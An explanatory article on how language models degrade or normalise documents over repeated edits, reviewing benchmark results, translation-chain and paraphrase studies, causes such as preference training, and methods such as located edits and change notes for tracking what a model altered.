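All 19 models lost content. The table shows the average scores of six of them after one, five and ten round trips. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

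| Model | After 1 | After 5 | After 10 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after one round trip but differed by 16 points after ten, so a short trial is a poor predictor of how a model will perform on a long job.

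Although average scores fall smoothly, a typical document comes through several round trips almost intact and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in one. These large drops account for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. Someone who checks the first few edits and finds nothing wrong may therefore stop checking before a large drop occurs.

The kind of damage also varied by model. In GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the weakest models, 70% to 73% of the loss was missing content. In the two Claude models, only 22% to 27% was missing content, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. The better models' errors are harder to spot because altering entries in a ledger, unlike deleting them, doesn't make it shorter.

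Seventeen of the 19 models still scored at least 98 on Python code after 20 edits, which is the researchers' threshold for trusting a model with such work. Most models did not reach that threshold in any other field, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT-5.2 scored higher on repetitive documents, such as tables and chemical records, than on ordinary prose.

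Scores fell more for longer documents, and the gap grew with each edit. The researchers cut documents from five fields to several lengths and gave GPT-5.4 the same edits at each length. After one round trip, the score was 97.3 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 for documents of about 10,000. After ten, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. Leaving out the unneeded files also made a bigger difference after more edits, raising GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 points after ten.

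### Why the loss slows down

If each round trip did as much proportional damage as the first, GPT-5.4 would keep 94.3% of the remaining score every time, and after ten round trips it would have

100 × 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56

The observed score was 71.5. In a longer run of 50 round trips, the same calculation predicts a score of about 5, but GPT-5.4 scored 58.7. The score fell by 5.7 points in the first round trip, 2.6 in the fifth and 0.6 in the tenth.

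Averaging over different documents explains part of the gap. Suppose half of the documents are easy and never lose anything, while the other half are hard and lose 11.4% in each round trip. The average after one round trip is again 94.3. After ten, the easy half is still at 100 and the hard half is at about 30, so the average is 65. The model has not changed during the run, but most of the damage to the hard documents has already happened. The real results vary in this way, since 45% of GPT-5.4's runs never had a large drop.

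Repeated edits also explain some of the slowing in the loss. If a model drops the footnotes when it splits a file, it can't lose them again when it repeats the edit. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 do and undo a single edit ten times, the average score fell only to 87.1, compared with 66.9 for a mixture of edits on the same documents. Laban and colleagues therefore expect that ten different edits per document would have produced larger losses. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the loss was already slowing during the first five round trips, when few if any edits had been repeated.

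Loss slows in later rounds because the fragile parts of the documents are already damaged, not because the model has become more reliable. A new kind of edit may still damage other parts.

### What the scores mean for real work

Laban and colleagues report that the three best models corrupt an average of 25% of document content. That figure is 100 minus the average of the three final scores, and doesn't mean a quarter of the words were wrong. In the recipe parser, for example, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Losing two lines of tips could therefore lower the score by 20 points, even if those lines made up a tenth of the text. The researchers checked that removing a quarter of a document would lower the score by at least a quarter, but the drop could be larger.

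The parsers compare only recorded facts, so a model could flatten the style of a recipe's introduction without losing points. The results therefore provide very little evidence about voice or tone.

The test is artificial, since nobody splits a ledger into files and merges it again ten times. It is hard to say whether it exaggerates the problem, and the study has no human baseline. The test is probably harsher than most office work in that many of its edits rearrange an entire document, while an ordinary request may concern one paragraph, and nobody checks the result between steps. It is milder in that its documents are only a few pages long and its instructions are precise. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the edit, which tends to be easier to reverse and may have raised the scores.

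Because each edit must have an inverse, the test also excludes the requests that matter most for an author's voice. "Convert the amounts to euros" can be reversed, but no instruction could recover the original wording after "improve the style". A good score therefore shows that content survived a series of reversible edits, but not that any single edit was done well.

After the paper caused argument, Microsoft, the researchers' employer, responded with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of overall capability or of what users experience. Microsoft says commercial systems can reduce such losses with checking loops and specialised tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurements of how much they help. The response also repeats the main finding, a loss of roughly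 19% to 34% for strong models.

The newest of the 19 models came out in March 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. Among OpenAI's models, scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, so the newer models may well lose less. They seem to have no published DELEGATE-52 scores yet.

### Regenerating a file or changing it in place

In the main test, the models wrote out every file again in full, which gave them a chance to alter sentences that the edit had nothing to do with. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models a basic harness, the software that lets a model act on files. After ten round trips, the models scored about 6 points lower on average with the harness than without it. The losses ranged from 3 points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to 9 for GPT-4.1. This is surprising, because editing a file with a program that changes only the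 relevant lines removes the risk of altering the others.

The design of the harness may be the cause. It let models read, write and delete files and run Python code, but it had no command for replacing a single passage. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper by Laban and colleagues, the user simonw objected that reading a file and then writing it all out again is the same risky process with an extra step. The usage figures partly support him, since GPT-4.1 relied on writing out files for 75% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 for 49%.

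However, GPT-5.4 used code alone for another 45% of the tasks and still did slightly worse than without tools. It also had the advantage of opening only 16% of the unneeded files, while the version without tools had to read them all. When the researchers removed those files, the version without tools scored 77.8, 9.5 points more than the version with tools. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this harness but weak evidence about editing in place. Repeating the test with a proper replacement command would be more informative, although it would not help much with edits that reorganise a whole file.

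Most research on editing in place concerns computer code, where developers use three main formats.

| Format | What the model writes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | The complete text again | Any part of it may change |
| Search and replace | The exact old passage, then the new one | The old passage may occur more than once |
| Unified diff | Changed lines marked with plus and minus signs, with nearby lines and line numbers | Models often get the line numbers wrong |

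*Copy-as-Decode* (2026) compares the formats on 97 edits whose correct results were known. Search and replace failed on 11, each time because the passage to be replaced also appeared elsewhere in the file. Unified diffs avoided this problem but took 17% to 64% more tokens. A program derived the edits from the correct answers, so these figures show the limits of the formats, not how well models use them.

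Studies with models favour search and replace. *SWE-Tester* (2026) adopts it because models struggle to give the precise line numbers that a unified diff needs. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a format resembling the unified diff made edits markedly less accurate, apparently because it included unchanged lines. Search and replace was about as accurate as naming a block of code and rewriting it, but it could fail if the file contained the symbols used to separate the old passage from the new.

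These results may not apply exactly to prose. Sentences seldom repeat word for word, so an ambiguous match should be rarer in an essay than in a program, though contracts and recipes often repeat wording. The software can also refuse any replacement whose old passage does not occur exactly once. The model then has to quote a longer passage, so an ambiguous match causes at most a delay.

*LEDGER* (2026) sets up a comparison on documents instead of code, with 1,900 test cases, including 160 that involve three to five dependent edits. In its main baseline, the model reads the entire document but changes only the target section. Beating that baseline would show that a model can manage with less to read, but since the baseline already changes only one section, it would not show that doing so is safer than writing out the whole file.

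The best argument for located edits is that software replaces one passage and copies the rest character for character, so the rest can't change. The model can still soften a claim or make a phrase blander inside the replaced passage, but a reader has far less text to check.

### Translation chains and the telephone game

Free rewriting has no inverse, so researchers study it by feeding a model its own output and comparing each version with the first. In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next and laugh at what comes out at the end. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news report began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language,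 Llama 3.1 8B changed the story like this:

| Translations there and back | What the story said |
|---|---|
| 2 | The driver was fined, and the slab damaged a car worth "up to" £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus was fined $50,000 after a large rock fell off it |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock struck it and caused an explosion |
| 100 | A small car received the compensation |

Many readers would accept the small addition of "up to". By the tenth version, the text gave the car's value as the amount of the fine, and by the fiftieth it described the culprit as the victim. The number 50,000 stayed in every version, which shows why checking that the figures match is not enough.

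Chains through French, German and Dutch lost facts much more slowly than chains through Thai or Chinese. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less of some languages in training. They also conclude that more complex chains cause more distortion, but their comparison doesn't separate complexity from the number of translations. A cycle through four languages takes five translations, and a cycle through two takes three. After ten cycles, only 5% to 6% of the original facts survived in both settings, although one text had been translated 50 times and the other 30, so the longer route was no worse per translation.

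Models preserved clearly more facts when the prompt told them not to add, omit or modify details than when it only asked for a translation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, also clearly helped. A chain through French kept losing facts at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature close to zero it lost a few in the first two cycles and then almost none. This makes sense because once a cycle returns the text it started from, a model that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat that cycle indefinitely. The tests of prompts, temperature and rephrasing each used only 30 articles.

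Rephrasing is closer to what an editor does. When Mohamed and colleagues asked the models to rephrase articles repeatedly while preserving their full meaning, the wording quickly moved away from the original. Facts disappeared more slowly, but were still disappearing after 100 rounds. Very few people would rephrase a text that often, and the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the experiment shows the long-term trend but doesn't measure how much a current model would lose in three or four rounds.

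### What an attractor is

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that repeated rewriting makes texts drift in a particular direction rather than at random. They started with 20 texts written by people, ranging from scientific abstracts to rude comments, and passed each through chains of 50 rounds. Each chain repeated one instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. After each round, they used programs to measure toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

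An attractor is a state that texts tend to reach after enough rewriting, whatever they were like at the start. To find one, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the values of a property at the beginning and end of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, texts end where they began and there is no attraction. If s is 0, they all end at the same value, which is the strongest attraction possible. For slopes between 0 and 1, the attractor is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I ÷ (1 − s). Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1 and the fitted line is 0.3 + 0.4 × the initial value. The attractor is then 0.5. A bitter text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.1, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.66. Averaging the two would show a moderate rise in positivity and hide the cheerful text's decline.

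Perez and colleagues found that attraction was stronger when the instruction allowed more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts after many rounds also often differed significantly from those after one, so a model's first rewrite did not show what the last would look like. The study used older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but its definition is still useful. It also gives a way to check an editing tool, by seeing whether very different texts come out more alike.

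An attractor can also be a loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase their own paraphrases and found that the texts often settled into a cycle of two, with the model turning version A into version B and then B back into A. Adding randomness or switching between prompts or models did not prevent this. A user who keeps asking for "another version" may therefore get the same two in turn.

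A text can stop changing from one rewrite to the next and still differ from the original. In the temperature experiment, the French chain made errors early and stopped changing soon afterwards, with the errors still in place. A check that compares only the two latest versions will miss such errors because both versions contain them.

### Chains of people

People distort texts in chains too. In classic experiments described in *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one person read a passage, wait a while and write it down from memory, then gave that version to the next person. He called this method serial reproduction. One passage was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his English participants found strange. As it passed from person to person, it became shorter, lost names and puzzling details, and turned into a more conventional story.

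Later experiments showed that some content survives better than other content. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) found that people passed on gossip and other accounts of social relationships more accurately than information that did not involve such relationships. Models may share some of these preferences. According to Perez and colleagues, one earlier study of model chains found human-like biases towards gender stereotypes and towards social and threatening information, while another found that models, unlike people, strongly favoured factual information.

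The resemblance to Bartlett's results is striking, but his participants had to remember the text, while a model has it in the prompt. Forgetting explains much of what people lose, but it can't explain why a model replaces a word in its prompt. Scribes who copied manuscripts are a closer comparison, because they also had the text in front of them and made similar changes. Editors of ancient texts traditionally follow the rule that, when two manuscripts differ, the harder reading is more likely to be the original, because a scribe is more likely to have replaced a strange word with a familiar one than the reverse. The rule has many exceptions, but it would be a sensible starting point for reconstructing a passage from several machine rewrites.

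Scribal copying also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the oldest version and correct later copies against it. A monastery could not do this if it had only the previous copy.

### A procedure for long jobs

1. **Keep the original where the model cannot change it.** Save every later version under a new name.
2. **Give the model only what it needs.** Send the relevant section, not the whole document, and leave out background files that the edit doesn't require.
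3. **Ask for located edits.** A suitable instruction is:

> Do not return the whole document. For each change, quote the exact passage you want to replace, with enough words that it occurs only once, and then give the new wording. Do not change anything marked LOCKED. If the edit seems to need a change there, ask me first.

4. **Let software apply the edits.** It should reject a passage that it can't find, or that it finds more than once.
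5. **Lock what must not change**, such as quotations, figures, names and agreed clauses. An instruction alone protects less than a constraint, as Navneet and colleagues found with regional expressions, so the software should also reject any edit that touches a locked passage.
6. **Use a program to move text.** To sort a ledger by type of expense, have the model label each entry and let a program do the sorting. The program can then confirm that every original entry occurs exactly once in the result.
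7. **Compare each new version with the original as well as with the last version.** Suppose that the gardener's "might have done for the beans" becomes "may well have killed the beans", then "probably killed the beans", then "killed the beans". Each step looks minor, and only the comparison with the original shows that the doubt has gone.

The comparison is necessary even when a program makes the edits. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion of Laban and colleagues' paper described a model that had to update a comment at the top of each file in a project. The model wrote a tool to do this, and the tool changed the line endings in every file.

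When a request does need a full rewrite, it is better to apply all the instructions to the original at once than to rewrite the rewrite. Combining instructions does make results worse. GPT-5.2's average score for a single round trip fell from 94.0 for edits involving one kind of operation to 82.6 for edits involving five. But its score after five successive round trips in the main test was lower still, at 74.4. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. If the result is unsatisfactory, the author can revise the instructions and start again from the original.

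## Why models normalise text

Four explanations for normalisation have some evidence behind them. All four could contribute to a single edit, but each makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Expectations outweigh the evidence | An unusual word is safer when the model can read it clearly, and safest when it resembles no common word |
| Copying and paraphrasing use different parts of the model | Strengthening the parts that copy word for word should reduce changes, even if the model's expectations stay the same |
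| Training on human preferences rewards standard prose | The same model should normalise more after that training than before it |
| Writing the whole text out again exposes all of it to error | Damage should appear far from the requested edit, and stop when software copies the rest |

### Expectations that outweigh the evidence

When a model copies a word, its choice depends both on what the input shows and on which words its training has made likely. Odds are a convenient way to combine the two:

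odds for the usual word = odds from expectation ÷ odds from the input for the unusual word

Suppose a page contains the misspelling "prbolem" and, to use invented numbers, the shapes of the letters favour "prbolem" over "problem" by 50 to 1. But "problem" is a common word and "prbolem" hardly ever occurs, so the model's expectations favour "problem" by 1,000 to 1. Together, these give odds of 20 to 1 (1,000 ÷ 50) in favour of "problem", a probability of about 95%.

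A model that read letters more accurately might have evidence of 100,000 to 1 for the misspelling. With the same expectations of 1,000 to 1 for "problem", it would favour "prbolem" by 100 to 1. A warning about typos changes the expectations instead. If it cut the odds for "problem" to 10 to 1, the first model, with evidence of 50 to 1 for the misspelling, would also keep "prbolem", by 5 to 1.

The clearest evidence that training text sets these expectations comes from older models. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, counted British and American spellings in C4, a large collection of web text. When a passage contained two words that are spelled differently in British and American English, both spellings were American in 75% of cases and both British in 15%. The researchers then gave T5, a Google model trained on C4, sentences that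 contained one such word and a gap for another.

| First word | Chance of American spelling in the gap | Chance of British spelling |
|---|---|---|
| American, next to the gap | 86% | 14% |
| British, next to the gap | 39% | 61% |
| British, ten words further away | 48% | 52% |

With the extra distance, T5 was almost as likely to choose the American spelling as the British one, although comparable pairs in its training text switched to American only 27% of the time. The evidence that the writer was British had weakened, while T5's general tendency towards American spelling remained. When Nielsen and colleagues trained T5 further on text with a balance of the two conventions, its preference for American spelling after an American word fell from 86% to 66%. Changing the training data changed the preference, so the link between them is causal. But T5 was filling gaps, so the experiment doesn't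 show how often a current model would change spelling when editing a text.

The evidence linking expectations to restored typos is weaker, because the systems in the FaithC4 test of misspelt pages differ in many other ways. Lee and colleagues also suggest that an altered word can lead a model to substitute a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "keto" when asked to read the highlighted word "health" in an audiobook listing. But the model gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of unaltered words and about 4% of altered ones, so most of these mistakes had little to do with spelling. The model may have read the wrong part of the page.

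A model can change a word even when the prompt contains the exact text. This can happen if the process that copies the exact token is weaker than the one that predicts a likely token.

### Separate parts for copying and paraphrasing

The layers of a language model contain attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of them, called induction heads, copy earlier text. Suppose a text contains the bird name "waxwing", which the model handles as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" occurs again, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "w" and makes that token, "ax", more likely to come next.

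In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second kind, which they call concept induction heads. These draw on the last token of a word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. To tell the two kinds apart, they recorded each head's output on a prompt that repeated a passage, then inserted that output into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with random tokens. A head was copying tokens if this raised the probability of the next token, and was apparently carrying a whole name if it raised the probability of the token after next within that name. Few heads ranked high on both measures.

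The researchers then switched off the highest-ranking heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. They tested the models on lists of ten words, with these results for Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Token heads off | Concept heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Much worse |

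Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear, because switching off its token heads damaged translation too. Feucht and colleagues liken the two routes to the way people read, and mention a patient with a brain injury who could reach a word's meaning but not its letters, and read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

The effect was easier to see in whole sentences. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* and switched off 32 token heads. The model kept "opalescent light" and "fiery orb" but dropped "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". It also changed "my comments to his lines" to the more usual "my comments on his lines". The novel's narrator is a foreigner whose English is slightly off, so the odd preposition is part of his voice.

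OLMo-2-7b made a worse mistake under the same treatment. In the original, the narrator rereads his own comments, but in OLMo's version he rereads the poet's lines. When asked to copy a short Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote different code that does the same job.

Feucht and colleagues intervened inside the models, so these findings about what the heads do are causal. Without enough token heads, a model that had been copying starts to paraphrase. All four models were base models, with no instruction tuning or training on human preferences, so a model can paraphrase in this way without either.

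It is reasonable to infer that ordinary normalisation happens because the concept heads outweigh the token heads, but the evidence is indirect. The paraphrases are individual examples, not a measured rate, and they were produced by switching heads off, which doesn't happen when a user asks for a proofread. A better test would strengthen the token heads in a current chatbot while it edits and check whether it keeps more of the original wording.

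Another experiment suggests why style might be lost while meaning survives. The researchers took the concept heads' output from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian and inserted it into a prompt that translated Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then often gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese, so the heads had carried the meaning without tying it to a language. They may also carry little information about whether an author wrote "I reckon" or "I think", but the researchers did not test differences of style.

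### Training on human preferences

After instruction tuning, developers usually ask people which of two answers to the same request is better. They often use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparison, without a separate reward model. With either method, if people favour familiar prose, the language model will learn to write it.

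Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether people do favour it. They assumed that a rating has three parts:

rating = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under a base model) + noise

A positive α means that people rate text higher for being typical. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, where both answers in each pair had the same score for correctness. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Raters therefore tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, even though both answers were rated equally correct.

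Zhang and colleagues use the term "typicality bias" for raters' preference for familiar wording among equally correct answers. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and part of the preference may be a sound judgement about clarity, since familiar wording is often easier to read. The ratings also concern answers to requests in general, whereas a rater judging an edit would need to check it against the original.

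The researchers then worked out what such ratings do to a model. Training normally rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of that penalty. Under these assumptions, the best the model can do is

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If two versions are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, so only the first affects the choice. Suppose the base model favours "I think" over "I reckon" by 3 to 1, and γ is 3. These numbers are invented, and the real γ depends on the developer's settings. The tuned model then favours "I think" by 3³, or 27 to 1, so it almost always chooses "I think" over "I reckon".

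Ties are much more common in tasks with many acceptable answers. There are thousands of acceptable ways to "improve" a story, so typicality can determine which one raters prefer. When the request is for an exact copy, the one right answer should beat every alternative if raters notice mistakes. This explanation therefore predicts stronger normalisation under looser instructions, in line with Perez and colleagues' finding that repeatedly rewritten texts converged more when the instruction allowed more freedom.

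Better raters might not solve the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a mathematical argument that the standard training method can amplify majority preferences even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In extreme cases, minority preferences have no effect on the model's output. If most readers preferred "we were" to "we was", a model trained this way could always write "we were".

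### Comparing models before and after tuning

Comparisons between stages of training mostly measure variety, or how much a model's answers to the same request differ. Researchers call a severe loss of variety mode collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises two such comparisons. One found that models' output was less varied after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after training on sample answers alone. In the other, Liu found that training on sample answers preserved variety and direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced it. After tuning, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the answers to each question all meant much the same.

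These comparisons point to preference training as a cause of lost variety, but it isn't the only one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on an artificial language whose true probabilities were known. Most of the models were less varied than the language, even though their training involved no human preferences. Some of those trained on the least data were too varied instead.

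A tuned model also retains much of its earlier variety, but it rarely produces the less usual wordings when asked for one answer. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety by asking models for several answers with a probability for each. An author could try the same approach by asking for five versions of a sentence, including unlikely ones, but the researchers tested it on tasks such as stories and jokes, not on editing.

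All of this is indirect evidence about normalisation, because variety and faithfulness are different. A perfect copier gives the same output every time, so it is completely faithful but has no variety. Normalisation makes different authors' texts more alike, while mode collapse reduces the differences between a model's answers to the same request. The same training could cause both, but a study of mode collapse does not show that models normalise text.

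A direct test would give one model the same texts and editing instructions at successive stages of its training. Some open models, including OLMo 2, are available at each stage. Base models follow instructions unreliably, so the prompt would need to include a few examples of faithful edits. If the model made larger changes after preference training, that would be strong evidence that preference training increases normalisation.

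### What reward models prefer

Reward models can magnify preferences that people hardly have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that surface features of text, such as length and jargon, had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models but −0.12 with people's choices, so people slightly disliked these features.

Dialect is a more direct test of whether reward models favour standard prose. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of texts in mainstream American English and African American English. The pairs came from two collections, which gave very different results.

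| Texts | Favoured mainstream English | Favoured the dialect | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, put into dialect by a program | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Dialect texts by people, with mainstream versions by people | 6 | 9 | 2 |

For the chatbot answers, the preference for mainstream English was medium to large in most models. However, the program applied fixed rules for grammar and spelling, which may have produced clumsy text, and the reward models may have penalised that as well as the dialect. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, students who spoke the dialect rated the converted texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

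The human-written texts avoid that problem, but most were tweets, and the reward models scored them as standalone texts, whereas developers use such models to score answers to requests. Mire and colleagues therefore give more weight to the chatbot answers. The human-written texts are still evidence that reward models don't always give dialect lower scores.

The researchers also checked whether the models rewarded replies in the user's own variety of English. All 17 preferred mainstream replies, whether the prompt was in dialect or mainstream English. A language model trained on such scores would learn to answer dialect speakers in mainstream English. This is some reason to expect it to standardise a dialect text too, but the program also produced these replies, and none of them was an edit. Researchers could test whether reward models favour standardising edits by giving one a dialect text,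 a request to fix only the spelling, and two edited versions, one of which also changes the grammar.

### Writing the whole text out again

A model that returns a complete document has to generate every sentence again, including those that the user did not mention. Suppose it makes one mistake per 10,000 tokens, another invented figure. In a document of 5,000 tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is

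1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 39%

If the model writes only a new passage of 50 tokens and software copies the rest, the chance is about 0.5%.

This explanation is partly a matter of logic, since a model cannot alter text it does not write. It shows where errors can occur but not what form they will take. An error in a sentence meant to stay the same could just as well make the wording stranger, so one of the other explanations has to account for why the wording becomes more normal.

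The sudden drops in DELEGATE-52, a test of long editing jobs, don't fit this calculation well, because independent errors would degrade a document gradually. In a cleaner experiment, the model would be asked to change one paragraph, writing out the whole text in one condition and only that paragraph in the other, and researchers would count errors by their distance from the paragraph.

### Testing the explanations against known results

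Four results from the studies of copying and rewriting help to separate the explanations.

| Result | Expectations | Separate copying parts | Preference training | Writing it all out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different companies change texts in the same direction | Fits | No clear prediction | Fits | No prediction |
| Chance in choosing words has little to do with most changes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit if errors are random slips |
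| Misspelt words lead to errors on other words | Possible | No clear prediction | No prediction | Allows the errors, but not the increase |
| Gemini-3-Flash restores no scrambled words | Fits if it reads letters very well | Fits if its copying parts are strong | Fits if copying is rewarded | No prediction |

**The shared direction** of the changes has at least two plausible causes, which are training on overlapping web text and similar kinds of preference training. Van Nuenen's study of personal stories favours preference training. If models only replaced rare words with common ones, their rewrites would have a plainer vocabulary, but in the study vocabulary became more varied, very common words became rarer, and dashes multiplied. These are features of polished prose, not of average web text. Training on web text could still explain them if it taught models what usually follows a request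 to improve something, so this evidence is only suggestive.

**Chance** plays a small part, judging by van Nuenen's repeated runs, which mostly agreed with each other. Belem and colleagues also found that always choosing the most probable word increased changes in certainty, so the changes come from the model's probabilities rather than random sampling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows how lopsided these probabilities can be. When prompts called for each of several options equally often, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of attempts. For some prompts, one option was over a million times more probable than another, a gap of more than 14 on a natural logarithmic scale. Doubling the temperature would reduce a gap of 14 to 7, which is still a ratio of about 1,100 to one.

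Translation chains are an exception, since lowering the temperature clearly helped. A little randomness can matter more when each error carries into the next translation.

**Errors on untouched words** are harder to explain. In FaithC4, they increased up to sevenfold from clean pages to scrambled ones among the general-purpose models. The models had to write out every word of both kinds of page, so writing everything out cannot by itself account for the increase. Systems with larger increases also tended to restore a larger share of spellings (rank correlation of about 0.9 across the 15 systems), so a common cause is plausible.

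A page full of odd spellings may lower the probability that a model assigns to ordinary words. If so, models should misspell some words that are spelled normally in the source. If they mostly skip words instead, they are more likely to have lost their place in the text. Examining the transcripts would be an easy way to check.

Gemini-3-Flash shows that a model can have strong expectations and chatbot training and still copy typos without correcting them. When asked to improve personal stories, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same company, changed them more than its two rivals did. The two results come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that correcting typos and polishing prose may have different main causes. The balance between evidence and expectation seems to matter most in copying, where there is one right answer. Preference training probably matters more in open-ended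 rewriting, where many versions are acceptable.

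## Telling readers and authors what was changed

When a model has edited a text, the author needs to know which words and claims changed. Readers need to know that a model worked on the text and roughly what it did, so that they can decide how far to trust the wording as the author's own. Authors and readers have to be informed separately, because an author can't tell from an "edited with AI" label that a "might" was lost, and readers don't learn about the edits just because the author approved every one.

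### Tracked changes and the model's own summary

A chatbot often returns an edited text with a line such as "I corrected the grammar and improved the flow". A program can instead compute the changes, as a word processor does when it compares two documents. It looks for the longest sequence of words that both versions share in the same order, and marks everything else as deleted or inserted.

A program that compares the two versions shows every changed word, unless it is set to ignore capitals or punctuation. But it doesn't explain why the changes were made, and it displays a new comma and a reversed conclusion in the same colour. It may also show a moved sentence as one deletion and one insertion, so the author has to check by eye whether the wording changed too.

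A model's summary of its edits is easy to read but may not match them. The model writes the summary by predicting likely text, and a likely summary of a grammar edit mentions grammar, whatever the model actually changed. Asking the model to put its changes in bold doesn't solve the problem, because the model adds the bold itself and can leave some changes unmarked.

Direct tests of these summaries are scarce. The closest evidence comes from language teaching. For *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (2023), Song, Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of sentences, one with a learner's errors and one corrected, and asked it to explain each error. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 explained only 60.2% of the errors, although it had both sentences in front of it. The researchers then split the job in two. A first step extracted a list of the individual edits,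 and GPT-4 explained the items on the list. People judged 93.9% of the resulting explanations correct in German and 98.0% in Chinese. The first figure measures how many errors the model covered and the others measure how many explanations were right, so the improvement is not simply the difference between them. GPT-4 is also an old model. Still, the design makes sense for any editing tool:

1. Software compares the two texts and numbers every change.
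2. The model explains each numbered change and says whether it is a correction, a change of style or a change of content.
3. Software checks that every number appears in the explanation.

The third step guarantees a complete list of changes, but not correct labels. If a model fails to detect that a change strengthened a claim, it may well label the change as style, so a person should still read the changes labelled as style.

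### A change note for one paragraph

Suppose an allotment holder writes this for a newsletter and asks a model to correct it:

> The allotments comittee met on Tuesday and most of us was against the new fence. It might of cost £900, which we havent got. If the council pays half, I'd think about it.

The model returns this:

> The allotment committee met on Tuesday, and most of us were against the new fence. It would have cost £900, which we do not have. We would consider it if the council contributed.

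A summary reading "corrected spelling and grammar and made the tone more professional" would be true, and it would leave out everything the writer most needs to know. A proper change note might look like this:

| Kind of change | Original | Edited | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | might | would | The price is now certain |
| Content | I'd think about it | We would consider it | One member's view is now the group's |
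| Content | pays half | contributed | Any contribution would now be enough |
| Style | havent got | do not have | More formal; the missing apostrophe went with the old wording |
| Style | I'd think about | would consider | More formal |
| Style | "If" clause first | "if" clause last | Different emphasis |
| Style | allotments; Tuesday | allotment; Tuesday, | Optional |
| Correction | comittee | committee | Spelling |
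| Correction | of | have | Grammar |
| Correction | was | were | Standard English; keep "was" if the dialect is deliberate |

The note should end with a version that makes only the corrections, so that the writer can take it without unpicking anything:

> The allotments committee met on Tuesday and most of us were against the new fence. It might have cost £900, which we haven't got. If the council pays half, I'd think about it.

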